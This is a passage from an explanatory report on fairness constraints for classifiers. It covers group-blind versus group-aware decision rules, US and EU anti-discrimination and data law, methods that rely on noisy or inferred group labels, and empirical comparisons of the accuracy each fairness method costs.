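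The best group-aware rule does at least as well as the best group-blind rule under any constraint, because a group-aware rule can ignore the group. In the example of six pedestrians, the group-aware rule made one more correct decision than the group-blind one, even with no fairness condition.

Reordering carries over as well, because the threshold $t(x)$ varies among members of the same group. But the optimal rules differ in whom they can affect. For equal acceptance rates, the weight is

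$$\frac{P(A=1\mid x)}{P(A=1)}-\frac{P(A=0\mid x)}{P(A=0)},$$

which does not depend on how likely the person is to qualify. A strict enough constraint can therefore reject someone who is certain to qualify and accept someone who is certain not to. For equal opportunity, the weight contains the factor $p(x)$, so someone with no chance of a positive label is always refused. For equal false positive rates it contains $1-p(x)$, so someone certain to have a positive label is always accepted, however much they resemble the other group.

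The hiring simulation shows how much the choice of constraint matters. According to its formulas, a rule based on experience alone hires about 54 percent of men and 14 percent of women. Its false negative rates are about 5 percent for men and 11 percent for women, and its false positive rates are about 3 percent and 1 percent. Equal opportunity therefore requires closing a gap of 6 points, rather than the 39-point gap in hiring rates. The optimal group-blind rule can close it almost entirely by changing decisions about people with around ten years of experience. Hair length would still decide some of those cases, but women with 12 or more years would keep their offers.

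In the admissions study, an equal-opportunity constraint would have had little to correct. The women who kept their positive labels were a random sample of those who had been admitted, so relabelling the others as negatives does not change women's expected false negative rate under any fixed group-blind classifier. A constraint on false positive rates could have harmed women. The relabelled women count as negatives, so a classifier that admits them appears to make more false positives among women, and the constraint would push it to admit fewer women.

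These calculations describe optimal rules, and a trained model may behave differently. The covariance constraint can only tilt a linear model's flat boundary, so it cannot confine the influence of hair length to borderline candidates. The experiments by Hou and Zhang and by Xian and Zhao impose error-rate constraints, but they report overall error and gaps between groups, not who moved up or down within a group.

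### Arguments for group-blind rules

Group-specific thresholds accept the people most likely to qualify within each group, but they refuse some people who are more likely to qualify than others they accept from another group. A group-blind rule without random draws at least gives people with identical records the same decision. In the lending example, a northerner with a fair record can object to how much weight the rule gives neighbourhood, but can't complain that a neighbour with the same record got a loan because of the neighbour's group.

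That complaint is more serious for some features than for others. Hair length is an absurd reason to hire someone. Attending a badly funded school is a better reason to give an applicant some credit, and it may identify disadvantage more precisely than race does. The people who choose the inputs can exclude features like hair length before training. In the lending example, excluding neighbourhood raises the error from 40 to 46 percent. Lipton and colleagues point out that people may also be tempted to add features that predict the group but not the outcome, because these features improve the constrained model's results.

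Some group-blind rules harm no one in the group they are meant to help. In the lending example, everyone the original rule approved still got a loan. Someone loses a positive decision only if their own threshold rises above their chance of a positive label, and an organisation can check for this before using the rule. It could also forbid such reversals, though this would limit how far the gap could close.

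Lipton and colleagues also object that a training constraint distorts the model's scores, so it is no longer clear what they estimate, and that the constraint's tuning parameter means little to a policymaker. This objection does not apply to all group-blind rules. The post-hoc methods keep the estimate of $p(x)$ separate from the decision, which makes it possible to report a person's estimated chance of repaying, the threshold applied to it and the inferred group membership that changed the threshold.

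That openness may be unwelcome. A bank that stores the probability that each applicant is black is using race, and its customers may find this hard to distinguish from asking applicants their race. If the features reveal the group almost perfectly, the rule works like a separate threshold for each group, whether or not a court would treat them the same. Lipton and colleagues think that in practice the features are unlikely to reveal the group completely but commonly reveal it in part.

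The practical case for group-blind classifiers is strongest when the protected attribute is unavailable at the time of the decision. Group thresholds cannot be used then, but a research sample or an old survey may contain enough data to fit a group-blind rule. The theoretical advantage of group thresholds also assumes accurate probabilities for every group, which Lipton and colleagues acknowledge can be hard to estimate from unrepresentative data. Group-blind methods need those estimates too, along with an estimate of group membership.

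## Legal and privacy limits on using the protected attribute

Group-blind training methods rest on the premise that a firm may use the protected attribute to train its model but may not give it to the model as an input, which *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* states explicitly. US law largely forbids employers and lenders from basing decisions on race or sex. It is much less certain that the law lets them use those attributes in training. The main support for allowing it comes from a few court decisions about written exams, and no US court appears to have ruled on a classifier trained under a fairness constraint.

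### Treatment and impact in court

In law, disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. It covers rules that openly classify people by race or sex, and neutral-looking rules that somebody adopts in order to discriminate, such as literacy tests for voters. A classifier that doesn't use the protected attribute therefore always avoids disparate treatment in the statistical sense, but may still count as disparate treatment in law if somebody adopted it in order to discriminate.

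Accurate statistics about a group do not justify explicitly classifying people by a protected attribute. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted that women live longer on average but still ruled against the employer, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, protects each worker as an individual.

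A claimant can prove disparate impact from a practice's effects, without proving intent. The Supreme Court first recognized such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where the company required a diploma and test scores that excluded far more black than white workers and had not been shown to predict job performance. Congress wrote these claims into Title VII in 1991 (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*). If a claimant shows that a practice disproportionately excludes one group, the employer has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary. If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by identifying an equally useful alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

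Neither kind of claim requires equal error rates, and a classifier that has them can still show disparate impact when base rates differ. For example, 50 percent of one group and 25 percent of another might be qualified. A classifier that accepts 80 percent of the qualified and 20 percent of the unqualified in each group would then accept 50 percent of the first group and 35 percent of the second. The second group's acceptance rate is 70 percent of the first's, and federal employment guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 80 percent as evidence of disparate impact. The employer could still defend the classifier as job-related. Constrained training matters to such a case mainly because it can produce the less harmful alternative that a claimant needs.

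### *Ricci* and the timing of a correction

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. The results would have left no black candidates eligible for the open posts, and the city discarded the scores because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had done well sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. It held that discarding the results because of the race of those who passed was disparate treatment, and that fear of a lawsuit could justify it only if the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance.

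The New Haven ruling depended on the fact that particular people had already earned a result and then lost it because of race. Lipton and colleagues find training constraints well aligned with this ruling, since they shape the test in advance. But the ruling does not distinguish between training and post-hoc adjustment. An organisation can set group thresholds before its first applicant arrives, or retrain a model after seeing how applicants fared.

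In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), unsuccessful applicants challenged a police exam in New York State. The county had given applicants an exam with 25 sections, and its advisers then chose nine to count, looking for a combination that reduced the disadvantage to black applicants but still predicted job performance. A federal appeals court upheld the exam because the county scored everyone in the same way and had not set out to harm anyone. This is feature selection with a fairness goal, because race data helped choose the inputs but the final rule did not use race. *Hayden*'s authority is uncertain because the trial court in *Ricci* relied on it when ruling for New Haven, and the Supreme Court reversed that result.

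### Where lawyers disagree

The objection to separate thresholds is that two people with the same record get different decisions because of their race or sex, whichever group benefits. In 1991, Congress banned using different cut-off scores for hiring tests, or otherwise altering their results, on the basis of race or sex. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), forbids lenders to consider race or sex in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. The Act does let lenders use age in statistically sound scoring systems.

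Courts have been more lenient about the use of sex in criminal justice. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process because the tool took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed, partly because including gender made the predictions more accurate. It did not decide whether using gender violated equal protection. Its reasoning would be hard to extend to race, because the US Supreme Court allows governments to classify people by race only in very narrow circumstances. In 2023, the US Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

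The best argument for treating training as lawful design is that no model is a neutral default. Developers choose the label, the features, the loss and the training records, and each choice changes who gets a job. A white applicant who would have succeeded under one possible model so has no right to that model. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, argues that courts should therefore first ask whether a particular use of race in design discriminates against anyone, instead of assuming that it does and requiring the same heavy justification as for affirmative action.

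Others think that training towards a group target is intentional classification. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that courts will probably regard many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action". In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court defined discriminatory purpose as acting because of a policy's effects on a group, not merely in spite of them. A training constraint fits that definition closely, because it changes the weights only to change one group's results relative to another's, and the code shows that purpose. Lipton and colleagues add that if the other features fully reveal the group, a group-blind rule should be as legally suspect as one that uses the attribute directly.

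One reply is that a policy can pursue a group-related aim through legitimate criteria. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld a selective school's new admissions policy, which the board had adopted partly to increase diversity. Admissions officers did not know applicants' race, and Asian American students still made up a larger share of those offered places than of those who applied. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting, so the question remains open nationally.

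The design argument has better support in these cases, but only for criteria that are independently justified. Nassau County chose among exam sections that predicted job performance. A constrained model that rewards long hair because women tend to have it would be much harder to defend. A constraint on error rates may also be easier to defend than one on selection rates, since it concerns mistakes about individuals and sets no target for the share of each group selected, but no court has endorsed that distinction for classifiers.

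### US policy since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which sets a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The stated reason is that this liability all but forces businesses to consider race and balance their results by race. The order directs agencies to give enforcement low priority, review pending cases and list regulations to repeal. It also directs the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose this liability.

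An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. Regulations are easier to change, and the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, effective 10 December 2025. The U.S. Department of Transportation has made the same change. Private claimants have been unable to sue for disparate impact under Title VI since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so these programmes faced such claims mainly from the agencies that funded them.

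Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes a tension between the rescission and guidance from July 2025, in which the Attorney General recommended that recipients of federal money evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. The same guidance warned against choosing neutral criteria as stand-ins for race or sex. An organisation might therefore audit a model as recommended and then find that correcting it carries a legal risk.

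Credit rules changed the most. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* rule (2026), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not authorize disparate-impact claims. Regulation B had assumed the opposite for nearly fifty years, based on congressional reports from the 1970s. The CFPB argued that the Act's text matters more than those reports, and that it has no phrase about effects like the Fair Housing Act's ban on acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Opponents argued that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote ECOA, and that intent is hard to prove when a complex model makes the decision.

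The CFPB also worried that disparate-impact liability leads lenders to consider protected characteristics when they design their policies. Lenders do this when they train a classifier to have equal error rates across groups. The new rule does not make such training unlawful for that reason, but it weakens the legal incentive for it and keeps the ban on disparate treatment. For US lenders outside housing, the balance of legal risk has therefore shifted against using the attribute at all. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and some states have similar laws. The rule also narrows an older exception for programmes that extend credit to disadvantaged groups. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies.

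The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and a federal court in Washington is considering a challenge to it. The plaintiffs include housing groups and companies whose work includes detecting and reducing bias in credit models (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, 2026). They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that written arguments run until 12 January 2027 and expects the losing side to appeal.

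### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans organisations from holding or otherwise processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not among these categories, so a constraint on error rates for men and women faces fewer obstacles than one for ethnic groups.

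The European Union's AI Act of 2024 created an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems who need such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Its preamble gives the example of risk-scoring tools for public permits, where bias could keep some groups from getting a service. The change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

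The processing must still be strictly necessary. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an organisation has to show that synthetic or anonymized data would not be enough, limit reuse of the data, protect it and delete it once the bias has gone. A firm that retrains its model a year later may therefore have to collect the data again. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the wider permission creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to do so, but the amendment postponed that duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

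This permission to process the data does not make group-specific decisions lawful. In *Test-Achats* (2011), for example, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on accurate statistics. A European firm may therefore be allowed to use ethnic data to fit a group-blind classifier but not to set a separate threshold for each ethnic group.

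### Guessing who belongs to which group

Many firms have no group data to train with. US mortgage lenders must collect applicants' race and sex, but Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about them when people apply for other consumer loans. Lenders and regulators often guess race instead, combining how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the applicant's neighbourhood. During the 2026 rulemaking, lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using such guesses to check their own compliance.

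*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) studies how wrong group labels affect Hardt and colleagues' correction of yes-or-no predictions. It assumes that the organisation fits the correction with imperfect labels but knows each new person's true group. This could be true for an employer whose applicants state their sex, but not for a lender that never learns an applicant's race.

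They prove that the correction cannot widen the gap in either error rate under two conditions:

- Among people with the same true group and true label, mistakes in the recorded group are unrelated to the classifier's original predictions.
- For each true label, the shares of the two groups recorded wrongly add up to at most 100 percent, and neither share is itself 100 percent.

If the shares add up to less than 100 percent, any existing gap shrinks. Suppose the groups are equal in size, half the members of each are positive, and a classifier's false positive and false negative rates are both 10 percent in one group and both 30 percent in the other.

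| Group labels used to fit the correction | Gap in each error rate | Overall error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20 points | 20.0% |
| A random quarter wrong | 8.6 points | 25.7% |
| All correct | 0 | 30.0% |

Wrong group labels mix the groups together, so the classifier looks fairer than it is and the correction does too little. The smaller correction also reduces accuracy less. Awasthi and colleagues prove that in balanced cases like this one, a classifier corrected using group labels with moderate random errors is at least as accurate as one corrected using the right labels.

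The condition most likely to fail is that mistakes in guessing the group are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. This is plausible if a lender guesses race from surnames and predicts repayment from income, but less so if both the guess and the credit score use address. Suppose each group has 1,000 harmless people and a classifier flags 200 of them, so the false positive rates are equal. If the guesses wrongly place 100 flagged members of group B in group A, the measured rates become 27 percent for A and 11 percent for B. Equalizing the measured rates would then make the true rates unequal. Awasthi and colleagues show that such a correction can make a classifier less fair even when the condition is only moderately violated.

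A group-blind classifier responds differently to noisy labels. Among people with a given true label, let $\alpha$ be the share of those recorded as group A who really belong to it, and $\beta$ the share of those recorded as group B who really belong to A. If recording mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, then

$$\text{measured gap}=(\alpha-\beta)\times\text{real gap}.$$

Unless $\alpha=\beta$, a measured gap of zero means a real gap of zero, so a training constraint that exactly equalizes error rates across the noisy group labels also equalizes them across the true groups, ignoring sampling error. If the constraint permits a small measured gap, however, the real gap can be larger. With groups of equal size and a random quarter of labels wrong, $\alpha-\beta$ is 0.5, so a permitted gap of 5 percentage points allows a real gap of 10. The assumption is also more demanding during training,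 because the labeling mistakes must be unrelated to the decisions of every classifier that training might choose.

### The worst gap that the guesses allow

An organisation that doubts this assumption can instead calculate how large the real gap could be in the worst case. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (Bharti, Yi and Sulam, 2023) derives bounds for this. Calculating them requires knowing how often the attribute predictor is wrong, but not which people it misclassifies.

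In a simplified version, the predictor assigns 1,000 harmless people to each group and is wrong about 50 in each. The classifier flags 200 people in each predicted group, so the measured gap in false positive rates is zero. The real gap is largest if the classifier flags all 50 members of A who were placed in B and none of the 50 members of B who were placed in A. Group A then has 250 false positives among 1,000 people and group B has 150, so a predictor that is right 95 percent of the time can leave a gap of 10 percentage points undetected.

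Equalizing error rates across guessed groups can allow a larger gap between the real groups than letting the measured rates differ. Suppose the predictor puts 900 harmless people in A, all correctly, and 1,100 in B, of whom 100 really belong to A. If the classifier flags 20 percent of each guessed group, the real gap could be as large as 16 points. If it instead flags 150 of the 900 and 250 of the 1,100, the measured rates are 17 and 23 percent, but the real gap is at most 10 points in either direction. Bharti and colleagues work out when equalizing the measured rates minimizes the worst-case gap, and offer a different correction for other cases.

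These bounds are deliberately cautious because they are based on the worst possible pattern of mistakes, which will rarely occur in real data. They also widen quickly. With equal numbers of mistakes in two equal groups, each additional percentage point of error in the predictor adds 2 percentage points to the largest possible gap.

### Learning from privatized answers

People may be more willing to reveal their group if nobody can be sure their answer is true. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) studies a scheme based on randomized response. With two groups, each person's device might report the true group with probability 3/4 and the other group with probability 1/4. The organisation knows these probabilities but receives only the report.

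The privacy guarantee limits how much a report can reveal. A member of one group is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to give any particular report as a member of the other. Here the ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon=\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy.

This noise meets the earlier assumption by design, because the device doesn't use the person's features, label or decision. The organisation can therefore calculate the true groups' error rates from those of the reported groups. If the true false positive rates are 30 and 10 percent in two groups of equal size, the rates for the reported groups will be 25 and 15 percent, and doubling the gap recovers the real one. Mozannar and colleagues adapt existing fair training methods in this way and prove that, with enough records, the resulting classifiers come close to the best fair one.

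Correcting for the noise also increases sampling error. For groups of equal size, the number of records needed to measure a gap with the same precision grows approximately as follows.

| Chance of reporting the true group | $\varepsilon$ | Measured gap as a share of the real one | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.9 | 90% | 1.2 times as many |
| 75% | 1.1 | 50% | 4 times as many |
| 55% | 0.2 | 10% | 100 times as many |

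The loss of precision is greatest for small groups. If every defendant in the COMPAS data had reported their race truthfully with probability 3/4, the margin of error for white reoffenders' false negative rate would grow from almost 5 points to about 8.

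## How much accuracy equal error rates cost

Published estimates of the accuracy lost by equalizing error rates range from less than one percentage point to more than twenty. Differences in the data explain part of that range. But many comparisons are also between a classifier that leaves a large gap in error rates and one that leaves almost none, or between a classifier that uses each person's group and one that does not.

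### Three synthetic datasets

Zafar and colleagues first tested their training constraint on data they generated. Each dataset has 10,000 people with two features, split evenly between two groups (here A and B), and half of each group has a positive label. They trained logistic regression on a random half of the records, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over five such splits.

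In the first dataset, positives look the same in both groups, but group A's negatives are closer to the positives than group B's are. Without a constraint, the classifier is 85 percent accurate. Its false positive rate is 25 percent in A and 6 percent in B, while its false negative rate is 14 percent in both. Constraining the false positive rates tilts the decision boundary and cuts the gap between them from 19 points to 2. The false negative rates stay equal, and accuracy falls to 80 percent.

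In the second dataset, the gaps have opposite signs. Group A has a lower false positive rate than group B (14 against 30 percent) and a higher false negative rate (31 against 12 percent). Constraining either rate narrows both gaps to about 1 percentage point and lowers accuracy from 78 to 75 percent. The classifier predicts positive too readily for B, which causes both gaps by giving B more false positives and fewer false negatives. Fewer positive predictions for B therefore narrow both gaps.

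The 3-point loss in accuracy comes from how the data were built. Within each group, positives average 3 units more than negatives on both features. But group B also averages 3 units more than group A on the second feature, whatever the label, so any linear classifier that gives this feature positive weight raises B's scores relative to A's. The only useful linear rule with equal error rates ignores that feature. On the first feature, positives average 2 and negatives −1, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt5$, so a threshold halfway between them has an error rate of $\Phi(-1.5/\sqrt5)$, or 25 percent, which the trained classifier matched. A classifier that uses the group can subtract B's extra 3 units instead of discarding the second feature, which lowers the error rate to $\Phi(-\sqrt3/2)$, or 19 percent.

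In the third dataset, group A is harder to classify than group B. The centres of its positives and negatives are about 3 units apart, compared with nearly 8 in group B. A therefore has a higher false positive rate (33 percent versus 8 percent) and a higher false negative rate (26 percent versus 12 percent). Classifying fewer members of A as positive reduces its false positives but adds to its false negatives. When Zafar and colleagues constrained only false positives, the gap in false negatives grew from 14 to 19 points, and when they constrained only false negatives, the gap in false positives grew from 25 to 55 points. Accuracy fell from 80 percent to 77 percent with either constraint alone and to 69 percent with both.

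### Comparing methods at the same level of fairness

Zafar and colleagues report that their group-blind classifier is only about 5 points less accurate than two methods that use the protected attribute in decisions. One applies the same constraint but includes the attribute as a feature, and the other is Hardt and colleagues' group thresholds. On the first dataset, the 5-point difference comes from the runs that constrain only false positives, where the two group-aware methods are 85 percent accurate and the group-blind classifier is 80 percent accurate. But in those runs the group-aware methods' false negative rates differ between groups by 21 to 25 points, a gap the group-blind classifier does not have.

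The table compares the runs in which each method came closest to equalizing false positive and false negative rates across groups. The figures in brackets are the remaining gaps in those two rates, in percentage points.

| Dataset | No constraint | Group-blind constraint | Group-aware constraint | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, false positives differ | 85% (19, 0) | 80% (2, 0) | 83% (7, 1) | 80% (0, 2) |
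| Second, opposite gaps | 78% (16, 19) | 75% (1, 1) | 80% (1, 2) | 79% (0, 1) |
| Third, A harder to classify | 80% (25, 14) | 69% (1, 6) | 77% (14, 6) | 67% (2, 0) |

On the first dataset, the group-blind classifier is as accurate as the group thresholds. On the third, it is 2 points more accurate, but it leaves a 6-point gap in error rates that the thresholds close. Allowing a gap of that size could easily raise accuracy by 2 points, as it did in the earlier lending example. The group-aware constraint's 77 percent accuracy is not comparable with either result, because it leaves a 14-point gap.

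Leaving the protected attribute out of decisions clearly lowers accuracy only on the second dataset, by 4 or 5 points. On that dataset, the methods that use the attribute are even slightly more accurate than the unconstrained classifier, because knowing the group lets them use the second feature properly.

### COMPAS

On the COMPAS data, unconstrained logistic regression was 66.8 percent accurate. Black defendants had a false positive rate of 35 percent and a false negative rate of 31 percent, compared with 17 and 61 percent for white defendants. The two gaps have opposite signs, as in the second synthetic dataset, so each method reduced both gaps even when it constrained only one rate.

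| Method and constraint | Accuracy | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 66.8% | 18 points | 30 points |
| Training constraint, both rates | 66.1% | 3 points | 11 points |
| Reweighting, both rates | 66.0% | 1 point | 9 points |
| Group thresholds, false positives only | 65.9% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Group thresholds, both rates | 64.5% | 1 point | 1 point |

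The training constraint looks 1.6 points better than thresholds if one compares only the runs that constrain both rates. But it leaves an 11-point gap, and thresholds that constrain only false positives leave smaller gaps at almost the same accuracy. So does the reweighting method, a simple baseline that Zafar and colleagues devised for comparison. It retrains the classifier with ever larger penalties on the mistakes that fall on the worse-off group. (It was much less dependable elsewhere: on the third synthetic dataset it ended with 38 percent accuracy and a 43-point gap.)

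These differences are small for a test set of 2,639 people, which gives a margin of error of nearly 2 points on a single accuracy figure, although comparing methods on the same people is more precise. Predicting that nobody reoffends would be right for 53 percent of these defendants, so the classifier adds only about 14 points of accuracy, and the fall from 66.8 to 64.5 percent loses about a sixth of that gain.

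In the table, closing most of the gap in error rates reduces accuracy only a little, and closing the rest reduces it more. This is to be expected when the gaps in false positive and false negative rates have opposite signs. Suppose two groups of equal size have base rates of 60 and 40 percent, and in both groups the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. Classifying people as positive when their probability of being positive is above 50 percent minimizes mistakes but gives the groups very different error rates.

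| Gap in each error rate | Overall error |
|---|---|
| 28 points | 29.5% |
| 14 points | 29.8% |
| 0 | 30.9% |

Closing the first 14 points of the gap in error rates lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and closing the last 14 lowered it by 1.1. Moving a threshold slightly changes decisions only for people whose chance of a positive label is close to 50 percent, and either decision about them is nearly as likely to be wrong. Moving it further also changes decisions about people for whom the classifier was more confident.

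This works because both groups have the same ROC curve and can move along it. If one group is harder to classify, as in the earlier lending example, closing the gap lowers accuracy from the start.

### A group-blind test on real data

Every method in the COMPAS comparison used race in its decisions, so the 2017 paper does not test group-blind decisions on real data. The 2019 journal article does, using records of 84,868 pedestrians whom New York police stopped in 2012 on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Police found no weapon on 97 percent of them, so Zafar and colleagues kept a sample of 5,832 people, half of them armed, and trained classifiers on 19 features.

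A positive prediction here means "no weapon". The unconstrained classifier would have let 38 percent of armed black pedestrians and 11 percent of armed white pedestrians pass. It would have stopped 19 percent of unarmed black pedestrians and 31 percent of unarmed white pedestrians.

| Method, both rates constrained | Accuracy | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75.1% | 27 points | 12 points |
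| Training constraint, group-blind | 64.2% | 5 points | 4 points |
| Training constraint, group-aware | 72.6% | 7 points | 7 points |
| Group thresholds | 72.2% | 2 points | 6 points |

Withholding race lowers accuracy by about 8 percentage points at roughly similar fairness. Guessing would be right half the time in this sample, so the group-blind classifier loses more than 40 percent of the unconstrained classifier's advantage over guessing, compared with about 12 percent for thresholds.

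That is a much larger loss of accuracy than the 5 points reported in 2017, but withholding the protected attribute may not account for all of it. The covariance constraint can only tilt a flat decision boundary, and a better group-blind rule might lose less accuracy. The loss also depends on the features. In Hou and Zhang's experiment on the Adult census data, withholding sex made no noticeable difference, probably because it could be inferred from the other columns.

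The 2019 article also repeats the COMPAS experiment with the corrected constraint, again using race as a feature. Accuracy falls from 66.4 to 65.4 percent, and the remaining gaps are 2 and 3 points instead of 3 and 11. Group thresholds reach 63.2 percent accuracy with gaps of 2 and 1 points. The corrected constraint therefore looks better than thresholds on this dataset, but a 2-point lead in accuracy is weak evidence with about 1,600 people in each test set.

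### The price in a lender's profit

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but few lenders would. Hardt and colleagues instead calculated how much profit different fairness conditions would cost, using the 2003 American credit scores discussed earlier. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender breaks even on applicants with an 82 percent chance of not defaulting, so one bad loan cancels the profit from about four and a half good ones.

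| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| A separate profit-maximizing threshold for each race | 100% |
| One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Ignoring race barely reduces the lender's profit here, because the lender has no fairness condition to meet and the score already contains most of the information race would add. Requiring equal opportunity reduces profit by 7 percent. Requiring equalized odds reduces it by 20 percent, because the lender can no longer benefit from its more accurate scores for white applicants.

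The calculation requires only the distribution of scores and the default rate at each score, so it does not test any training method. All the rules that meet a fairness condition use the applicant's race, so a lender that had only the score could not reproduce their decisions.

### Eleven thousand models

By 2023, hundreds of papers had proposed alternatives to group thresholds, and many reported better results. Cruz and Hardt suspected that much of the reported improvement came from two mistakes in the comparisons.

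Researchers usually set thresholds to equalize error rates exactly but let training methods leave some gap between groups. This makes the comparison misleading, because a training method that leaves a 5-point gap may seem to preserve more accuracy than thresholds, although thresholds allowed the same gap would preserve just as much.

The other mistake is to compare methods that use different underlying models. If a new method uses boosted trees and the thresholds use scores from logistic regression, the new method may do better because boosted trees predict better. A fair comparison requires knowing how accurate the constrained model would have been without its constraint, but it isn't obvious which unconstrained model corresponds to it.

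Cruz and Hardt's solution is "unprocessing", roughly the reverse of post-hoc adjustment. They take the constrained model's scores and choose whichever group thresholds give the highest accuracy, with no fairness condition. The result is an unconstrained classifier built from the same scores. For each dataset, the full procedure was:

1. Train 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with randomly chosen settings.
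2. Unprocess all of them on validation data and pick the most accurate.
3. Adjust that one model's thresholds for every slack from zero upwards, in steps of one percentage point.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

The five main datasets come from the American Community Survey, a US government survey, and have between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each. The tasks include predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. Cruz and Hardt ran each task with four racial groups and again with only the two largest. They also used a smaller medical survey, and trained 11,000 models in total. They avoided the COMPAS dataset because of its known defects.

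In all eleven cases, adjusting the thresholds of the most accurate model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. The other models included those trained with two versions of the reductions approach, with FairGBM, and with two methods that alter the data before training. The reductions approach also took at least ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees, while finding the thresholds took seconds.

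On three of the five main datasets, the most accurate model came from boosted trees combined with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt think such a method had found better scores, perhaps because it used more computing time, rather than a better way to trade accuracy for fairness. Their unprocessing results support this. On the income data, the constrained models performed much like the unconstrained ones once their thresholds were free, so the constraint had hardly changed what the scores could achieve.

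This is the best evidence on how thresholds compare with training constraints, but it does not help someone who may not use race in decisions, which is theTARGET situation for which Zafar and colleagues designed their method. Applying the thresholds requires knowing each person's race. The article lists race among the data's demographic features but does not specify whether the models took it as an input. If they did, the benchmark compares only methods that use race, and if they did not, the thresholds had information that the other methods lacked. The benchmark also did not test the 2017 method.

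The benchmark also contains only tabular data, on which the scores of boosted trees are probably close to Bayes-optimal. The margins of error were wide on the medical survey, which has only 49,075 records, and Cruz and Hardt suggest that smaller datasets may produce exceptions. Two of the main datasets are a weak test when limited to two racial groups, because the most accurate model already had a gap below 1 point.

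### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Jiang and Dobriban recently applied Xian and Zhao's post-hoc thresholding method to the large income dataset with five groups, aiming for gaps of at most 5 points in both error rates. Accuracy fell from 79 to 78 percent, while the gap in true positive rates fell from 24 points to 6 and the gap in false positive rates from 9 to 6. On COMPAS, accuracy also fell by about 1 point, and the remaining gaps were 9 points in true positive rates and 4 in false positive rates.

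Accuracy drops much further when classifiers must meet fairness conditions beyond equal error rates. When Jiang and Dobriban also required equal selection rates and equally reliable positive predictions, accuracy on the income data fell to 69 percent. In another experiment, they dropped the conditions on selection rates and false positives but required similar true positive rates and similar reliability for both positive and negative predictions. Accuracy fell from 78 to 57 percent, even with 10 points of slack. The impossibility theorems rule out meeting all such conditions exactly, and in these experiments even coming close greatly reduced accuracy.

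Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied the group thresholds in Fairlearn, a widely used software package, to eight prediction tasks from seven data sources. On law school data, the thresholds cut the larger of the boosted trees' gaps in error rates from 53 points to less than 1. Removing race from the model's inputs still left a gap of 52 points before adjustment, which the thresholds cut to 2.

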